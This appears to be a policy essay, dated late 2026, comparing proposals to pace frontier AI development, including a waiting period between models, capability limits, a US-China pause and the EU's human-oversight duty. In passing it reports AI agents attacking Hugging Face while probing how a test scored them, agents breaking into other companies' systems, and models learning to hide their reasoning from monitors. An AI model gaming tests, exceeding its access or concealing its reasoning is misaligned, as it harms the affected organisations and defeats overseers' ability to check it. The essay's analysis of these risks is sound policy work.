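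- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail is close to a definition of successful oversight. But Burnham did not say what should happen to a company that cannot meet it, and none of the four guardrails limits the pace of AI development. AISI is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami. Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, though he accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. If the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete keep doubling in length every five months, they will be about five times as long by then.

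Burnham also cited a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had enabled. The attack is a reason to keep powerful models away from criminals, but it provides little evidence about whether developers can supervise those models, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a government computer may have the AI fully under control.

### What would set off a delay

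Four months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic endorsed the letter, which its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. People could support developing tools to slow AI development without agreeing on when to use them.

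The main proposals differ a good deal on that question.

| Proposal | What sets off a delay | Who decides | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A company builds a much stronger model | Lawmakers set the rule | Outside tests, and evaluators inside the companies |
| OpenAI's limits | AI reaches an agreed lead over human ability | AI companies, by agreement | A shared measure of capability, possibly perplexity |
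| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The approach of superintelligence | The American and Chinese governments | Each country has to verify what the other is doing |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | A product for a high-risk use lacks adequate human oversight | The EU sets the rule, and the product's provider applies it first | Usually the provider's own assessment, backed by national regulators |

All but the last of these proposals need some way to recognise dangerous progress in AI research. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, aims to find suitable thresholds because experts have not agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. In comments on a proposed American framework for governing advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that even self-improvement and loss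 of control lack agreed tests. The framework would leave a government centre to develop them later with the companies it would be testing.

### A wait between models

Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. His plan for legislation also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training.

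A fixed wait has little effect when progress is slow and a large effect when it is fast. The table shows what a 90-day wait would do if all work on the next model stopped during the wait.

| Time to build each model without a wait | Time with a wait | Resulting pace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 80% of the old pace |
| 6 months | 9 months | 67% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 25% |

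A company could complete at most about four such steps a year, however quickly AI learned to do research. This limit is well suited to the danger in *AI 2027*, where the time between important advances shrinks from months to days. The slowdown would be smaller than the table suggests, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose "much stronger" means twice as capable on some scale. Seven successive improvements of 10% make a model 1.95 times as capable, and no single step comes near the threshold. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait, instead of with the one just before it.

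Ninety days is also not long for a serious review. METR's fairly lightweight review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared 97 days after the last events the report covered. Evaluators who already work inside a company could start sooner, which is probably the best argument for including them in the plan. They could also see whether staff were quietly using the new model during the wait, which outsiders could not.

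### Limits on AI's lead over people

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

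This proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. If AISI is right that there is no reliable evidence that today's techniques will work on much stronger systems, companies would have to stop at the next limit until they had some. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found that a central claim rested on an analogy, and a company eager to pass a limit would have a strong incentive to accept such an argument when judging its own safeguards. If competitors agreed to restrict their products, they could also break competition law, so they would probably need governments to approve the agreement.

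Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric. Its advantages are that it is a single number and that developers already measure it during pretraining. Models also get better at reasoning without writing it down as their perplexity falls, which is one of the changes that make them harder to monitor, so a limit based on perplexity might slow that change too.

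Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a company could spend its computing power on training its model to complete long tasks, which would make the model more useful and more dangerous without changing its perplexity. More reinforcement learning could also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals, so a limit that slowed one threat to oversight might speed up this one.

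Perplexity is also an odd measure of AI's lead over people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than humans did. By that standard AI passed people years ago, when it could do very little unsupervised work. Perplexity can be used to rank models against one another, but somebody would have to determine which score corresponds to a dangerous lead. A combination of measures would be harder to game, but it would also give companies more to dispute.

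### An agreement between America and China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, calls for the American and Chinese governments to enforce a much longer delay. The group's current forecasts suggest that superintelligence could otherwise arrive around 2028, so putting it off until 2040 would delay it by about twelve years, almost 50 times as long as Amodei's 90-day wait.

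Neither country would accept such a delay on trust. Computing power is the easiest thing to verify, because training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors can count chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses. They have much more difficulty telling what the chips are calculating, or finding a small group of researchers with a better algorithm.

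Better algorithms would gradually make a limit on chips less effective. If the computing power needed to train a given model halves every year, then after twelve years training it takes 1/4,096 as much. A data centre far too small to concern inspectors in 2028 could by then be large enough to break the agreement. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power or also restrict some research, which would be more intrusive and harder to verify than counting chips.

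A twelve-year delay could help researchers find ways of checking AI that do not depend on its written reasoning, but only if somebody funded the research and companies let outsiders test the results. Without that work, the same problem would return in 2040.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates products instead of the pace of research. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Depending on the risk, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For some systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

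A strict reading of Article 14 could slow AI considerably. If nobody can understand a system well enough to oversee it, its provider should not be able to sell it for hiring, policing or the Act's other high-risk uses. But providers can usually assess their own products, and the article requires them to make oversight possible, not to guarantee that a busy employee will do it well.

The article also does little about the situation in AI 2027, where an AI is used to design its successor. That use is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts most research and testing that happens before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

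The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow sixteenfold during the 16-month delay for the listed uses. Companies did need technical standards that were not ready, but the amendment delayed the oversight rule while the systems it covers kept improving.

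### How a forecast became a plan

In May 2025, a month after AI 2027 came out, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Congressional staff have taken part in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to the Senate in September 2026.

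AI 2027's influence on policy is hard to separate from that of real events. Kokotajlo testified two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Burnham based his appeal on AISI's letter and a cyberattack. Burnham's "tipping point", at which AI improves itself without human direction, resembles the scenario's turning point, but he could have arrived at the idea without reading it there. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965, and AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

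Vance's answer shows that the same story can support opposite policies. AI 2027 describes both an AI that escapes human control and a Chinese rival only months behind. Readers who worry more about the AI will want to slow down, while those who worry more about China will want to speed up. The authors meant the race as part of the danger, but readers may remember only one part of the story.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a prediction, so readers can compare it with events. Its later *AI 2040* describes a future that the team wants, and governments' failure to follow it would not show that it was bad advice. A plan with a 10% chance of adoption may still be worth proposing if the alternatives are worse. However, the team had failed to make the politics of a longer slowdown believable even in a story, and a plan would have to overcome those political obstacles in reality.

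A forecast's record is also harder to interpret when the forecast serves as a warning. If AI 2027 persuaded governments to slow AI development, the slowdown would make its predicted dates wrong. Critics could then cite the missed dates as proof that the warning had been unnecessary.

### Rivals who keep going

The most common argument against slowing AI development is that others will not slow down. President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority and rejects international guardrails. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his post saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

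A country that is ahead can tolerate a short delay. The best Chinese models are about four months behind, so American companies could wait 90 days once and probably stay ahead. They could not do it twice unless something slowed their rivals too. The delay itself would slow rivals somewhat, because companies that copy the leader's released models have less to copy when the leader waits. Still, a waiting period in one country can only allow time for an international agreement, not replace one.

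Whether such an agreement is possible depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose a government values winning at 100, a joint slowdown at 60, and either losing the race or losing control of AI at zero. If its rival slows down, the government can race and win, but with a chance *p* of losing control. Racing is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 60 only if *p* is below 40%. If the rival races, slowing down means losing, so the government races too unless it thinks disaster is certain. Two governments that both put *p* above 40% would therefore prefer to slow down together, but each would still race if it expected the other to cheat. Better verification could lead both to slow down by easing that fear, even if their preferences stayed the same.

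### Rules that suit the largest companies

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they regulate (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Large companies can afford risk assessments and outside tests more easily than small ones, and a leading company that helps write the rules may write them to suit itself.

The waiting period is poor evidence that the proposal is meant to protect the leading companies. It applies when a company builds a much stronger model, so it would mostly delay the leaders and let others catch up. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers from the paperwork until their models became powerful enough to matter.

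Sacks's objection is stronger when applied to the measures. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the measure that would limit OpenAI, and Anthropic, which the limit would also bind, criticized it. Both may be right on the technical points, but neither should have the final say. An independent public body could choose the measures if it had the staff and computing power to test them. According to ABC News, the American government's AI institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. At that rate, the American institute's entire budget would pay for the AI used by about 17 researchers over 250 working days.

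### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths if a more capable AI would have found a treatment sooner. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib warns that misdirected rules could needlessly hold back innovation, harm global welfare and even prevent discoveries that would make AI safer. He doubts that an AI would choose to improve itself because, like its makers, it could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals. But AI companies are already using their models to build better ones, whether or not the models would choose to do so.

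The longer a delay lasts, the more danger it must remove to be worthwhile. Suppose advanced AI would bring steady benefits for 50 years and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A three-month delay would give up 0.5% of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it eliminates a risk of catastrophe greater than 0.5%. For a twelve-year delay, the threshold is 24%. This calculation leaves out people who would die during the delay, which would raise the threshold, and benefits after the 50 years, which would lower it. Even so, someone could reasonably support Amodei's wait and reject the longer one in *AI 2040*.

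A delay need not stop all useful work. Under Amodei's proposal, a new model would have to wait before helping to build its successor, but customers could keep using existing models and researchers could study the new one. If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right that hospitals and other organisations take years to adopt new tools, a few months' delay would make little difference to most patients.

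### Making policy from a story

A vivid scenario can lead governments to prepare for the specific threats it describes and neglect more ordinary failures. AI 2027 depicts a scheming AI and a theft by China, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to find out how a test scored them. A law aimed only at AIs that plot against their makers might not have covered those agents.

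Governments can protect themselves against a wrong forecast by asking whether a policy would still make sense if nobody had written the story. Independent testing and prompt incident reports clearly would, since the events of 2026 justify them without any forecast. A waiting period is also fairly easy to justify, because it would do little harm if the forecast is wrong. If AI stops speeding up its own development, much stronger models will arrive rarely, and companies will rarely have to wait. The twelve-year delay in *AI 2040* depends far more on the forecast. If superintelligence was never going to arrive before 2040, the two governments would have built an elaborate inspection system to prevent something that was not about to happen.

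Waiting for proof is also risky, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and inspectors need time to train. Governments could prepare for a long delay without committing to one by registering large data centres, funding verification research and agreeing in advance which measurements would trigger talks. They would need companies to share those measurements, including results from unreleased models.
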